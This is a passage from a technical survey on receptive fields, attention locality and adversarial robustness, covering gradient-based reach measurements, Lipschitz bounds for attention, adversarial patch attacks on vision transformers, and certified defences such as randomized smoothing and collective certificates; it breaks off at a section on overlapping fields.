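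How a head computes its output helps explain the second observation. If a head moves an amount $\delta$ of weight from token $j$ to token $k$, its output changes by $\delta(v_k - v_j)$, where $v_j$ and $v_k$ are the two value vectors, so the output barely changes when the vectors are similar. Much of the dispute concerned recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, so each word's vector already summarises some of its surroundings and may resemble its neighbours' vectors.

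Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones to see whether a task needs attention at all. The second compares training runs with different random seeds to see how much the weights normally vary. The third transfers frozen weights into a simpler diagnostic model, and the fourth trains a complete model to produce deliberately different weights. Training did produce such weights, but they did poorly in the diagnostic model, which suggests that the learned weights contain information about the task that the alternatives lack.

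Locality raises a narrower question: which tokens does the output depend on? Jain and Wallace's first observation still holds here. Attention weights can help with a task, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found, and still rank the tokens poorly by influence. The second observation also matters because it suggests that the same information was available at several positions. In that case, an attention map shows where the network read the information but not which words it came from. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that to find which input tokens matter most, researchers should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients or the removal of tokens.

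### Measured reach in models with sliding windows

Sliding windows set an exact limit on the theoretical receptive field, which allows a direct comparison with the effective one. A window of $W$ tokens includes the current one, so each layer reaches $W-1$ tokens further back and $L$ layers reach $L(W-1)$. *LT2* (2026) proves this by induction for a layer applied repeatedly. Most writers round the result to $LW$.

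Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, measured the effective field with gradients. If $g_m$ is the gradient of the next-token prediction with respect to the vector of input token $m$, the token's share of the influence is

$$s_m = \frac{\|g_m\|_2}{\sum_n \|g_n\|_2}.$$

Starting at the most recent token, they added up these shares until they reached 99%. Their models had 12 layers and had trained on texts of 512 tokens. The measurements used texts of about 2,048 tokens:

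| Window | Window × layers | Tokens holding 99% of the gradient | Reach in windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,200 | under 512 | under 5.1 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 768 | 6.4 |
| 160 | 1,920 | 1,024 | 6.4 |
| 320 | 3,840 | 1,536 | 4.8 |

The models with windows of 120 and 160 tokens used a little over half of their theoretical field. The last row is harder to interpret because the text was shorter than the theoretical field, so no measurement could have come close to 3,840.

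The reach measured from gradients predicted how the models behaved on long texts. Models whose reach stayed under 512 tokens, the length they had trained on, kept the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at 8,192 tokens. The model with a window of 160 had a reach of more than 512 tokens, and its perplexity rose from 6.4 at 512 tokens to 67 at 1,024. Training the same model on 1,024 tokens, enough to cover its reach, kept perplexity at 6.2 even at 8,192. But Chi and colleagues measured the reach of the models with windows of 160 and 320 at a length where those models were already failing, and a working model may have a different reach.

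Chi and colleagues also tested ALiBi, a method that lowers each attention score in proportion to distance instead of cutting it off. In its standard form, the 99% field covered all 2,048 tokens. When the penalties were eight times as steep, the field shrank to 768 tokens.

### Why stacked windows fall short

In MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao argues that the effective field of stacked windows is a small multiple of $W$ regardless of depth. Ericsson (2025), in *what i've been reading*, sets out the derivation. It assumes that every token spreads its attention evenly over its window. Without skip connections, influence then follows the same random walk as in a convolution with a kernel of width $W$, and after $L$ layers its standard deviation is

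$$\sigma_L \approx 0.29\,W\sqrt{L}.$$

Here, however, the steps go only backwards, so the centre of the influence also moves back by $(W-1)/2$ tokens per layer. With ten layers and a window of 1,000, the centre lies about 5,000 tokens back and the standard deviation is about 900. The spread therefore grows with the square root of depth, while the centre's distance from the output grows in proportion to depth.

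With skip connections, a share $\alpha$ of each vector stays in place and only $1-\alpha$ comes through attention. To cover a distance $d$, influence has to pass through attention at least $d/W$ times. Xiao's bound on the influence is therefore proportional to $(1-\alpha)^{d/W}$. If one ignores anything below 1%, the reach is

$$\frac{4.6\,W}{-\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

which is $2W$ for $\alpha = 0.9$ and about $1.5W$ for $\alpha = 0.95$. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

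But depth should appear, because a deeper network offers more layers at which the steps can take place. Two steps can fall in 66 different pairs of layers in a 12-layer network and in 1,128 pairs in a 48-layer one. Under the same assumptions, the full distribution gives the following distances, measured in windows:

| Share carried by the skip connection | Average, 12 layers | 99% of influence, 12 layers | Average, 48 layers | 99% of influence, 48 layers |
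| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.0 | 8.3 | 24 | 28.6 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 12 | 17.4 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Strong skip connections keep the reach far below the theoretical limits of 12 and 48 windows. At 12 layers the result is close to Xiao's, but at 48 layers even the average distance exceeds his limit of two windows. Chi and colleagues measured roughly five to six windows for 12 layers, which is closer to the row for 50%. That does not establish the strength of the skip connections in their models, because trained heads do not attend evenly. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token at the far edge of its window can carry that token's content across a full window with little dilution.

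Recent papers give different figures for the effective field. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) gives it as window times depth, which is really the theoretical field. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) follows Xiao in describing a field that grows less than proportionally with depth and is biased towards recent tokens. The convolutional argument carries over more directly to image models, where attention can extend in both directions. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) applies this argument to linear attention, which has no softmax and requires less computation, and concludes that the range grows more slowly than depth.

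### Recency in language models

Models with full attention have no such limit, but their predictions still depend mainly on recent text. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) removed one earlier sentence at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. About 90% of sentences at short range helped the prediction, compared with 55% to 60% of those beyond 500 tokens. The largest contributions came from recent sentences. The figure for distant sentences is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half would appear to help even if removing them had only random effects.

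*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) looks for the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model still predicts the next token correctly and confidently. This measures how much text is enough, which can be less than the model uses. A name that appears both 10 and 500 tokens back may influence the prediction from both places, even though the nearer mention is enough. The method also leaves out tokens that the model doesn't predict well from the full text.

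*Forgetting Transformer* (2025) uses a method that takes less compute and needs no ablation. It compares the average prediction error at different positions in a text. If the error is lower at token 100 than at token 90, the ten extra tokens at the far end of the context must have helped. If the two errors are equal, either those tokens were useless or the model failed to use them. The average can also hide rare predictions that depend heavily on distant tokens.

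Two other recent papers measured the decay with distance, but neither directly measured how an output depends on its input. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found in four models that attention fell exponentially and then levelled off over distances of 5 to 100 tokens. The rate differed between architectures. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) measured how strongly the training loss responds to the attention between two tokens in HypeNet-2B, a model that combines different types of layer. This response also decayed exponentially with distance, so training mostly adjusts links between nearby tokens.

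### State-space models

In state-space models such as Mamba, the decay follows from the architecture. They update their running summary $h_t$ at every token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t b_t(x_t).$$

The diagonal matrix $A_t$ has entries between 0 and 1, which determine how much of the old summary is kept. An earlier token $x_s$ affects the output at $t$ only through the product of the matrices in between. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that this influence shrinks at least exponentially with the distance $t-s$ within one layer. The reach can still be long, because the rate depends on the largest entry of any $A_t$. If that entry is 0.9, the product falls below 0.003% after 100 tokens, but if it is 0.999, up to 37% can remain after 1,000.

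Wang and colleagues also measured the gradients in Mamba models of several sizes. Influence fell almost exponentially with distance, both before and during training, so the recency bias does not come from the data alone. They also hid a false statement in a long document and asked models to retrieve it. Mistral-7B, a transformer, was about equally accurate wherever the statement was, while Mamba-Codestral-7B was more accurate when the statement was near the end.

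They then trained several sequence models to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, which the models read pixel by pixel as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each model made its prediction at an extra token after the last pixel. The first or last 32 tokens correspond to one row of the image, and Wang and colleagues corrupted one or the other with random noise:

| Model | Accuracy, intact image | First 32 pixels corrupted | Last 32 pixels corrupted |
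| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so noise in 3% of the input left Mamba little better than guessing. The bottom row of a photograph rarely shows much of the object, and the model was sensitive to it mainly because it came last in the input. H3 is also a state-space model but lost far less accuracy, so the size of the effect depends on the design. Wang and colleagues call the test an adversarial attack, but random noise is a weak attack. An attacker who chose the 32 values deliberately could do at least as much damage.

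## Why a small measured influence does not bound an attacker

Effective receptive fields and attention maps describe how a network responds to small changes near ordinary inputs. Robustness depends on the network's largest response to any input within the adversarial budget. That response can be much larger than the measured one, because an attacker searches for inputs on which the network behaves unusually.

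### A linear example

How much harm an attacker can do through a region depends on the attacker's budget, even in a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights add up to 1. The ten inputs near the output's position hold 90% of the weight, or 0.09 each. The 90 far inputs share the remaining 10%, or about 0.0011 each.

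Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the best attack changes each input in proportion to its weight. It moves the output by $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights involved, which is $\sqrt{10} \times 0.09 \approx 0.285$ for the near inputs and $\sqrt{90} \times 0.0011 \approx 0.0105$ for the far ones. The attacker therefore gets 27 times as far by spending the budget near the output. Other budgets give other ratios:

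| What the attacker may change | Effect through near inputs | Effect through far inputs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any inputs, total $\ell_2$ change of $\epsilon$ | 0.285 $\epsilon$ | 0.0105 $\epsilon$ | 27 |
| Every input by at most $\epsilon$ | 0.9 $\epsilon$ | 0.1 $\epsilon$ | 9 |
| One input, to any value in [0, 1] | up to 0.09 | up to 0.0011 | 81 |
| All inputs of the group, to any value in [0, 1] | up to 0.9 | up to 0.1 | 9 |

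An attacker who may set the far inputs anywhere in [0, 1] can move the output by up to 0.1 without changing the near inputs. The shift reaches 0.1 only if every far input starts at the opposite end of its range from where the attacker needs it. If they all start at 0.5, the limit is 0.05. The attacker can flip a label if the possible shift is larger than the score's distance from the decision threshold.

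Spreading the same 10% over 9,000 far inputs instead of 90 raises the first ratio from 27 to 270 but leaves the second at 9. Influence spread thinly over many inputs therefore has almost no effect under an $\ell_2$ budget but keeps its full effect under a per-pixel limit. The usual maps of an effective receptive field differ in the same way. With 90 far inputs, a map of absolute gradients gives them 10% of the influence, which matches their share of the effect under a per-pixel limit, while a map of squared gradients gives them 0.14%.

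### When the gradient changes

Because a linear model has only one gradient, the figures above are true bounds. In a nonlinear network, the change in the output is the sum of the gradient's effects along the whole path from the original input $x$ to the altered input $x + \delta$:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt.$$

A measured map supplies the gradient only at the start of the path, where $t = 0$.

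Suppose a network outputs the average of its near inputs plus $10 \max(0, m - 0.9)$, where $m$ is the average brightness of the far inputs. If $m$ stays below 0.9 in every test photograph, the gradient with respect to the far inputs is zero in all of them, and covering the far region with a grey square doesn't change the output. But an attacker who paints the region white raises the output by 1, which is the most the near inputs can contribute. Averaging over more photographs would not reveal this unless $m$ exceeded 0.9 in some of them.

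A worst-case version of the effective receptive field would replace each gradient with the largest one that occurs anywhere within the attacker's reach:

$$\bar{I}_d = \sup_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x') \right|.$$

If this number is small for every far input, the far region is harmless within the budget. Finding the number requires a proof that covers all inputs, because sampling could miss the worst one.

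### How a negligible token takes over a head

An attention head can behave much like the network with the bright far region. Its output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where the weights $a_j$ come from a softmax over the scores $s_j$. For simplicity, let the values $v_j$ be single numbers. Raising one score increases that token's weight and lowers all the others in proportion, so the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j v_j - a_j \sum_k a_k v_k = a_j (v_j - o).$$

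A token with a low weight thus has a low first-order influence through its score. (Its influence through its value is also low, since $\partial o / \partial v_j = a_j$.) But the weight itself grows almost exponentially with the score until it is no longer small. For a token with a weight of 0.001 and a value that exceeds the output by 1, the numbers are as follows:

| Rise in score | New weight | Change in output predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
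| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.007 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.009 | 0.89 |

When the token's attention score rises by 9, its weight increases about 99 times as much as the initial gradient predicts. The gradient grows along the way, and by the time the token has half the weight, it is 250 times as large as it was at the start. After the full rise, the token has 89% of the weight, so an attacker who also chooses the token's value controls most of the head's output.

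Whether an attacker can raise a score by 9 depends on the network and on how much the attacker may change the input. The score is a scaled dot product of the query, a vector computed from the token that attends, and the key, a vector computed from the token it attends to. When the query and the weight matrices have large norms, a small change in the attended token can change its score a lot.

### Lipschitz constants

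A function has a Lipschitz constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. This bound holds for every input, including those an attacker constructs. If the highest label score exceeds the next by $M$, no perturbation smaller than $M/(2K)$ can change the label, because each score can change by at most $K$ times the perturbation's size. For convolutional and fully connected networks, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid, though often loose, value of $K$.

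This approach fails for ordinary attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. To see why, take three tokens that are single numbers, $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and let each score be the product of two tokens. The first token is zero, so its scores are all zero and it attends equally to all three tokens. If it moves slightly away from zero, its scores for the other two tokens move apart in proportion to $t$. The values of those two tokens also differ in proportion to $t$, so the effect on the output grows with $t^2$. The derivative of the first token's output with respect to its own value is $(1 + 2t^2)/3$, which is 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds this derivative for all inputs.

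Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when the size of its inputs is limited, and the normalisation layers in most transformers do limit the inputs to each attention layer. But the constant depends on the permitted range and can be very large. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes dot-product attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih also proposed a version of attention with a global Lipschitz constant. Its scores are negative squared distances between tokens instead of dot products, and queries and keys share one weight matrix. Their bound on the constant still grows with the number of tokens $N$, as $\log N$ or $\sqrt{N} \log N$ depending on the norm. LipsFormer, a later design, replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity and also changes the normalisation and the skip connections. Even so, *Lipschitz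 Thinking* (2026), a review of networks that are robust by design, reports no known transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

### Concentrated attention and sensitivity

Two recent bounds that depend on the attention weights support the idea that a sparse attention map is stable when a single token dominates it, but they do not support this for other sparse maps.

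Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the norm of an attention head's derivative $J$ at a given input:

$$\|J\|_2 \le \|W_V\|_2 \left( \|P\|_2 + 2 \|X\|_2^2 \, \|A\|_2 \, \max_i \|M(p_i)\|_2 \right).$$

$X$ contains the token vectors, $W_V$ is the value matrix, $A$ is the scaled product of the query and key matrices, and $P$ is the attention map with rows $p_i$. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The first term covers changes that pass through the values, and the second covers changes in the attention weights. $M(p)$ is the derivative of the softmax, and its norm is at most $p_{(1)}(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in the row.

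If one token has 99% of the weight, this limit is at most 0.02. If 1,000 tokens share the weight equally, it is 0.001. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two tokens have half the weight each. Such a row is very sparse, but a slight change in either score shifts weight from one token to the other. Since the bound uses the worst row of the map, one such row is enough to make the bound large. The first term can also grow when attention concentrates. If all the tokens of a 196-token image attend to the same one, $\|P\|_2$ is 14, compared with 1 for uniform attention.

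Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures the softmax differently. He lets every score move by up to a small amount and adds up the resulting changes in the weights. Per unit of movement, the largest possible total is exactly

$$\theta(p) = 4 \max_S \; p(S)\,(1 - p(S)),$$

where $p(S)$ is the combined weight of a group of tokens $S$. The maximum of 1 occurs whenever some group holds exactly half the weight. The attacker then raises all the scores in the group and lowers all the others.

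By both measures, a row with one dominant token is stable ($\theta$ is 0.04 when that token has 99%) and an even split between two tokens is the worst case. The results differ for evenly spread attention, where Yudin and colleagues get almost no sensitivity and Emadi gets the maximum, because their budgets differ, as in the linear example. Moving 1,000 scores by 0.1 each is a small change under a limit on each score, but a large one under a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm, which is 3.2.

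Emadi also followed three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters through early training. Attention became much more concentrated, and the average weight of the top token in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174. But at every checkpoint and in every layer he sampled, at least half of the rows still had a $\theta$ close to 1. This follows from the inequality $\theta \ge 1 - p_{(1)}^2$, which gives a lower bound of about 0.97 for a top weight of 0.174. Only a minority of rows had a token dominant enough to lower the sensitivity.

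### Limits that hold over a whole set of inputs

Both of these results concern derivatives at one input. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds attention weights over a whole set of inputs. If each score stays within an interval of width at most $\Delta$, every weight stays between $e^{-\Delta}$ and $e^{\Delta}$ times its value at the midpoints of the intervals. When no score can move by more than 0.1 in either direction, a weight of 0.001 cannot exceed 0.00122. When the scores can move by 1, the limit is 0.0074. When they can move by 4.5, the factor is about 8,100 and the limit is uninformative, because it is above 1 and attention weights never exceed 1.

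A second limit shows when one token's dominance persists. Suppose that even the lowest possible score of the leading token exceeds the highest possible score of each of the other $n-1$ tokens by $\gamma$. The others then have a combined weight of at most

$$\frac{(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\gamma}}.$$

Suppose an attacker can move each score in a 1,000-token attention row by up to 1. If the top token's score is 12 above the others, it starts with 99.4% of the weight and keeps at least 95.7%. If its score is only 9.1 above the others, it starts with 90% and may fall to 55%. Rows that look similarly concentrated on ordinary inputs can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

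These limits require bounds on the scores. Finding the exact worst case for a head is hard when both the query and the keys can change, because each score is then a product of two changing vectors. Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, if each entry of their vectors can vary independently within an interval. In that case, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within 0.5% of the output's range once the score can vary by about 1 to 2. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute for many common sets of inputs. It is also easy if each token can only change to one of a list of alternatives, such as synonyms.

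For the hard case, Ataei derives certificates that become more accurate as the perturbation shrinks. On GPT-2 small, they were tighter than CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method, on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The query was fixed in this test so that the bounds could be compared with the exact answer. Each certificate covers only one head and changes to the vectors it reads. Changing a word alters those vectors through all the earlier layers, so a certificate for the whole network must also bound these effects.

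### Proving that a sparsity pattern persists

*Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2023) develops a related idea for networks in which some hidden units output exactly zero. In a ReLU network, many units are inactive in this way on any given image. Muthukumar and Sulam trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, and at most half of the units in each layer were active on any test image. Inactive units contribute nothing to the output, so a bound on the network's sensitivity could leave them out if they were certain to stay inactive.

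A representation $\Phi$, such as the last hidden layer, is sparse local Lipschitz at an input $x$ if there are a radius $r$, a constant $l$ and a set $I$ of inactive units such that every $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$ satisfies

$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|_2 \le l\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi_i(x') = 0 \ \text{ for all } i \in I.$$

The second condition distinguishes this from an ordinary local Lipschitz constant. To see how to prove it, consider a first-layer unit whose value before the ReLU is $w \cdot x + b = -c$, where $c > 0$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this value by at most $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, so the unit stays inactive as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < c / \|w\|_2$. For example, if two inactive units have weight vectors of length 1 and values of $-2$ and $-0.5$, both are certain to stay inactive up to a radius of 0.5, but only the first is certain to stay inactive up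 to a radius of 2.

Within the radius, one can delete the rows of the weight matrix that belong to the units in $I$. The smaller matrix has a norm no larger than the full one and usually gives a smaller $l$. If $M$ is the classification margin and $A$ is the matrix of the final linear layer, the label cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

$$\min\left( r, \; \frac{M}{2\,\|A\|_2\, l} \right).$$

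Counting on more inactive units lowers $l$, but it also lowers the radius $r$, because the radius depends on whichever of those units is closest to activating. Muthukumar and Sulam report that the constants for typical feedforward networks were two to three times smaller than the global Lipschitz constant, which is a useful but modest gain.

The zeros in this definition are inactive hidden units, not pixels. They matter for locality when all the units that read a far region are inactive. If a proof shows that these units stay inactive for all changes within the radius, then no such change to the region can affect the output. In the example with the bright far region, this would hold until the average brightness reached 0.9, so the proof would give the exact range over which the measured map can be trusted.

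Muthukumar and Sulam did not work out their method for attention, but their reasoning would apply to attention that selects a fixed number of entries, because the remaining entries get a weight of exactly zero. For example, if the ratings are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9 and attention selects two entries, the third stays excluded as long as every rating moves by less than 0.05. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the closest equivalent for softmax is Ataei's margin condition, which keeps the other weights small.

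### Attacks from distant regions

Tests on segmentation networks show that distant changes can alter labels. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, changed only parts of a street scene that did not overlap with the objects they wanted the network to mislabel. For example, they might alter a building so that the network labelled nearby cars and pedestrians as background. The attack aimed to change the target's labels while preserving all others. One version penalised the number of altered patches, so that the search automatically found a few effective places to alter.

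Nakka and Salzmann attacked five networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, at a resolution of 512×1024 pixels. One was a plain fully convolutional network (FCN). The other four also gathered context from far away, through dilated convolutions, pooling over large areas or attention. These four were vulnerable even when the attack altered less than 1% of the image. In the example they illustrate, the same kind of perturbation barely affected the FCN.

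Four of the networks, including the FCN, had the same ResNet backbone, so the difference probably comes largely from how they use context. A ResNet's theoretical field is hundreds of pixels wide, so the architecture alone does not rule out distant attacks on the FCN, yet they had little effect. This also gives some support to soft locality, though a stronger attack might still succeed. The networks that were easier to attack were also more accurate on unaltered images, since using context makes a network both more accurate and easier to attack.

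### Attacks on attention

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) used the effect in the softmax example to attack image transformers. It replaced a small square of the image with a patch designed to attract the attention of as many other tokens as possible. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet to as low as 0%. In a 224×224 image, such a patch is about 16×16 pixels, the size of a single token in many of these models. For DETR, a transformer that detects objects, the patches reduced the mean average precision, a standard score out of 100%, to less than 3%. The attacker in these tests knew the whole network, and the patches could be conspicuous.

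The attack works because the queries in a trained head often lie close together and far from the keys. If an attacker alters a patch so that its key moves towards this cluster, the patch's attention score rises for nearly every query. The patch becomes an artificial attention sink, but unlike most natural sinks, it can carry content that changes the output.

This is hard to detect from ordinary gradients. Lovisotto and colleagues split each head's gradient into a part that passes through the values and a part that passes through the attention weights. On a natural image, the second part was typically about 20 times smaller because the softmax was nearly saturated. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they mostly changed the values rather than the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues strengthened their attack by targeting the scores before the softmax, where the gradient does not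 vanish.

Training also makes large score changes easier to produce. In the first layer of ViT-B, the product of the query and key matrices could multiply a vector's length by up to 61 after training, compared with at most 0.8 at random initialisation. In DeiT-B, a similar model, the factor after training was 175.

Attacks that neglect the attention weights make vision transformers look more robust than they are. This may help explain why several groups reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, while others found them at least as vulnerable.

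### Defences

Nakka and Salzmann proposed detecting attacks instead of preventing them. Their detector compares a network's internal features at each position with those typical of the predicted classes, and flags positions where the features are unusual. It is meant to find the mislabelled pixels, which in an indirect attack are not the ones the attacker altered. Such a detector gives no guarantee, because an attacker who knows about it can try to keep the features typical of the predicted classes.

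Yudin and colleagues used their bound to train vision transformers with a penalty on the softmax term. The penalty pushes attention towards either one dominant token or an even spread. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 2/255. A four-step gradient attack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 91.1% to 27.5%. The model trained with the penalty had an accuracy of 88.8% without an attack and 32.6% under the same attack. But AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, reduced accuracy to 2.1% without the penalty and 3.6% with it.

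The penalty thus made the model slightly more robust at best. Part of the gain against the weaker attack may be misleading, because a smaller softmax derivative also shrinks the gradients that a gradient attack uses. These tests made small changes across the whole image, so they do not show how well the penalty would protect against a patch that redirects attention.

Yudin and colleagues mention two designs, ShiftViT and LipShiFT, that replace dot-product attention with an operation that shifts features between neighbouring positions. Other defences against patches rely on networks with small receptive fields.

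### Small perturbations and valid certificates

Soft locality still supports statements about small perturbations, provided that one can bound how fast the gradient changes. Let $g_{\text{far}}$ be the gradient with respect to the far inputs, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance anywhere within the budget. For a perturbation $\delta$ of the far inputs alone,

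$$|f(x + \delta) - f(x)| \le \|g_{\text{far}}\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta \, \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The measured map determines only the first term. With a far gradient of 0.0105, as in the linear example, and $\beta = 1$, a perturbation of size 0.01 moves the output by at most about 0.00016. For a perturbation of size 1, the limit is 0.51, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. In this case, the map is informative only for perturbations below about 0.02.

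Perturbations that look small can be far larger than this. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 2/255 is barely visible, but its $\ell_2$ norm is about 3. (In a ReLU network the gradient jumps, so no finite $\beta$ exists, and one needs a radius within which the relevant units do not switch.)

A certificate can also use soft locality without assuming that the measured map is correct. Randomized smoothing is valid for any network, so one can use a map, or a guess based on distance, to decide where to add more noise. If the map is wrong, the noise may hide inputs that the output needs. The certificate would then be weak but still true, whereas one that assumed pixels outside the effective receptive field had no effect would be false.

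## Certifying many predictions of a strictly local model

An attacker who wants to change many predictions of a strictly local model has to divide one budget among the receptive fields of those predictions. A collective certificate combines this constraint with base certificates for the individual outputs to prove that some predictions will stay the same, even if the attacker could change any one of them by using the whole budget on it.

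### Base certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, under randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, no perturbation $\delta$ smaller than the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ can change the majority label. With a noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$ and a majority probability of $q = 0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

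The noisy copies of the original and the altered input form two overlapping clouds whose centres are $\|\delta\|_2$ apart. The attacker gains most if all the copies with a different label lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, because the shift then moves the cloud straight towards them. In this worst case, the label's probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a perturbation of 0.3 lowers it from 99% to 87% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a perturbation of at least 0.58.

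The number of samples limits the radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses 2,000 noisy copies per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to estimate $q$. Even if all 1,950 agree, they show only that $q$ is at least 0.9985 with 95% confidence, so the radius cannot exceed $2.96\,\sigma$. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, the method certified 70% of a ResNet's predictions at a radius of 0.14.

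Graphs with binary attributes need a different kind of noise, such as deleting each edge with probability 0.4 and adding none. Suppose an attacker deletes $r$ edges. The noisy copies of the altered graph then have the same distribution as those copies of the original from which the noise happened to delete all $r$ edges, a fraction $0.4^r$ of the total. At worst, every copy with a wrong label is among them. The label is therefore safe as long as

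$$\frac{1-q}{0.4^r} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

For $q = 0.99$, this allows four deletions, or seven if the deletion probability is 0.6. The bound depends on how many edges the attacker deletes, not which ones, so a single number $p_n$ describes each output's certificate. It is the smallest number of changes at which the certificate fails, here five or eight.

### Dividing one budget

The simplest way to certify many outputs is to count those whose base certificates cover the whole budget. This count is valid but pessimistic, because it lets the attacker choose a different input for each output:

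$$\sum_n \min_{x'} \mathbf{1}\left[f_n(x') = f_n(x)\right] \;\le\; \min_{x'} \sum_n \mathbf{1}\left[f_n(x') = f_n(x)\right].$$

The left side is what the one-by-one count estimates, and the right side describes an attacker with only one input.

Suppose a model has four outputs with disjoint receptive fields. Each output's certificate fails after three changes inside its field, and the attacker may make seven changes in total. Considered separately, no output can be certified, because the attacker can make three changes in any one field. But the fields are disjoint, so attacking three outputs would take nine changes, and at least two of the four predictions must survive.

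For fields of any shape, an integer program finds the attacker's best division of the budget. Let $b_d$ be the number of changes at input $d$, $r$ the total budget and $N$ the number of outputs. Let $t_n$ be 1 if the attacker has made enough changes in the field of output $n$ for its certificate to fail. With the receptive-field indicator $\psi^{(n)}$, which is 1 for inputs that may affect output $n$, the program is

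$$\min_{b,\,t} \; N - \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d \psi^{(n)}_d b_d \ge p_n t_n, \quad \sum_d b_d \le r,$$

with whole numbers $b_d \ge 0$ and each $t_n$ either 0 or 1. The first constraint applies to every output.

Schuchardt and colleagues introduced this program in 2021. To prove that it gives a valid certificate, they take any altered input and restore the original values outside the field of output $n$. By strict locality, this does not change that output's prediction. The restored input contains only the changes inside the field, so if there are fewer than $p_n$ of them, the base certificate guarantees the original label.

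Integer programs can take a long time to solve. A linear program, which lets $b_d$ and $t_n$ take fractional values, is much faster. In the example, seven changes then defeat 7/3 = 2.33 certificates and leave 1.67. Allowing fractions only gives the attacker more options, so the true minimum cannot be below 1.67. Since the number of surviving predictions is a whole number, it must be at least 2, the same answer as before.

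The linear program can also give a much weaker guarantee. If all four fields share an input and the budget is two, every output is safe because each takes three changes to flip. But the linear program puts both changes on the shared input and counts two thirds of each output as lost. This leaves 1.33 outputs, which rounds up to 2, although all 4 are safe. Fixing $t_n$ at zero wherever $p_n$ exceeds the whole budget avoids the problem.

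Gaussian smoothing allows the same division, except that squared norms add up instead of counts. If several outputs have disjoint fields and each has a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.58, changing any one of them requires a perturbation in its field with a squared norm of at least $0.58^2 \approx 0.34$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 can therefore change at most two of them, whereas certifying each output separately guarantees none, because the budget exceeds every radius.

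### Overlapping fields

When receptive fields overlap, one change can count against several outputs. In the example with four outputs, three changes each and a budget of seven, the results are as follows:

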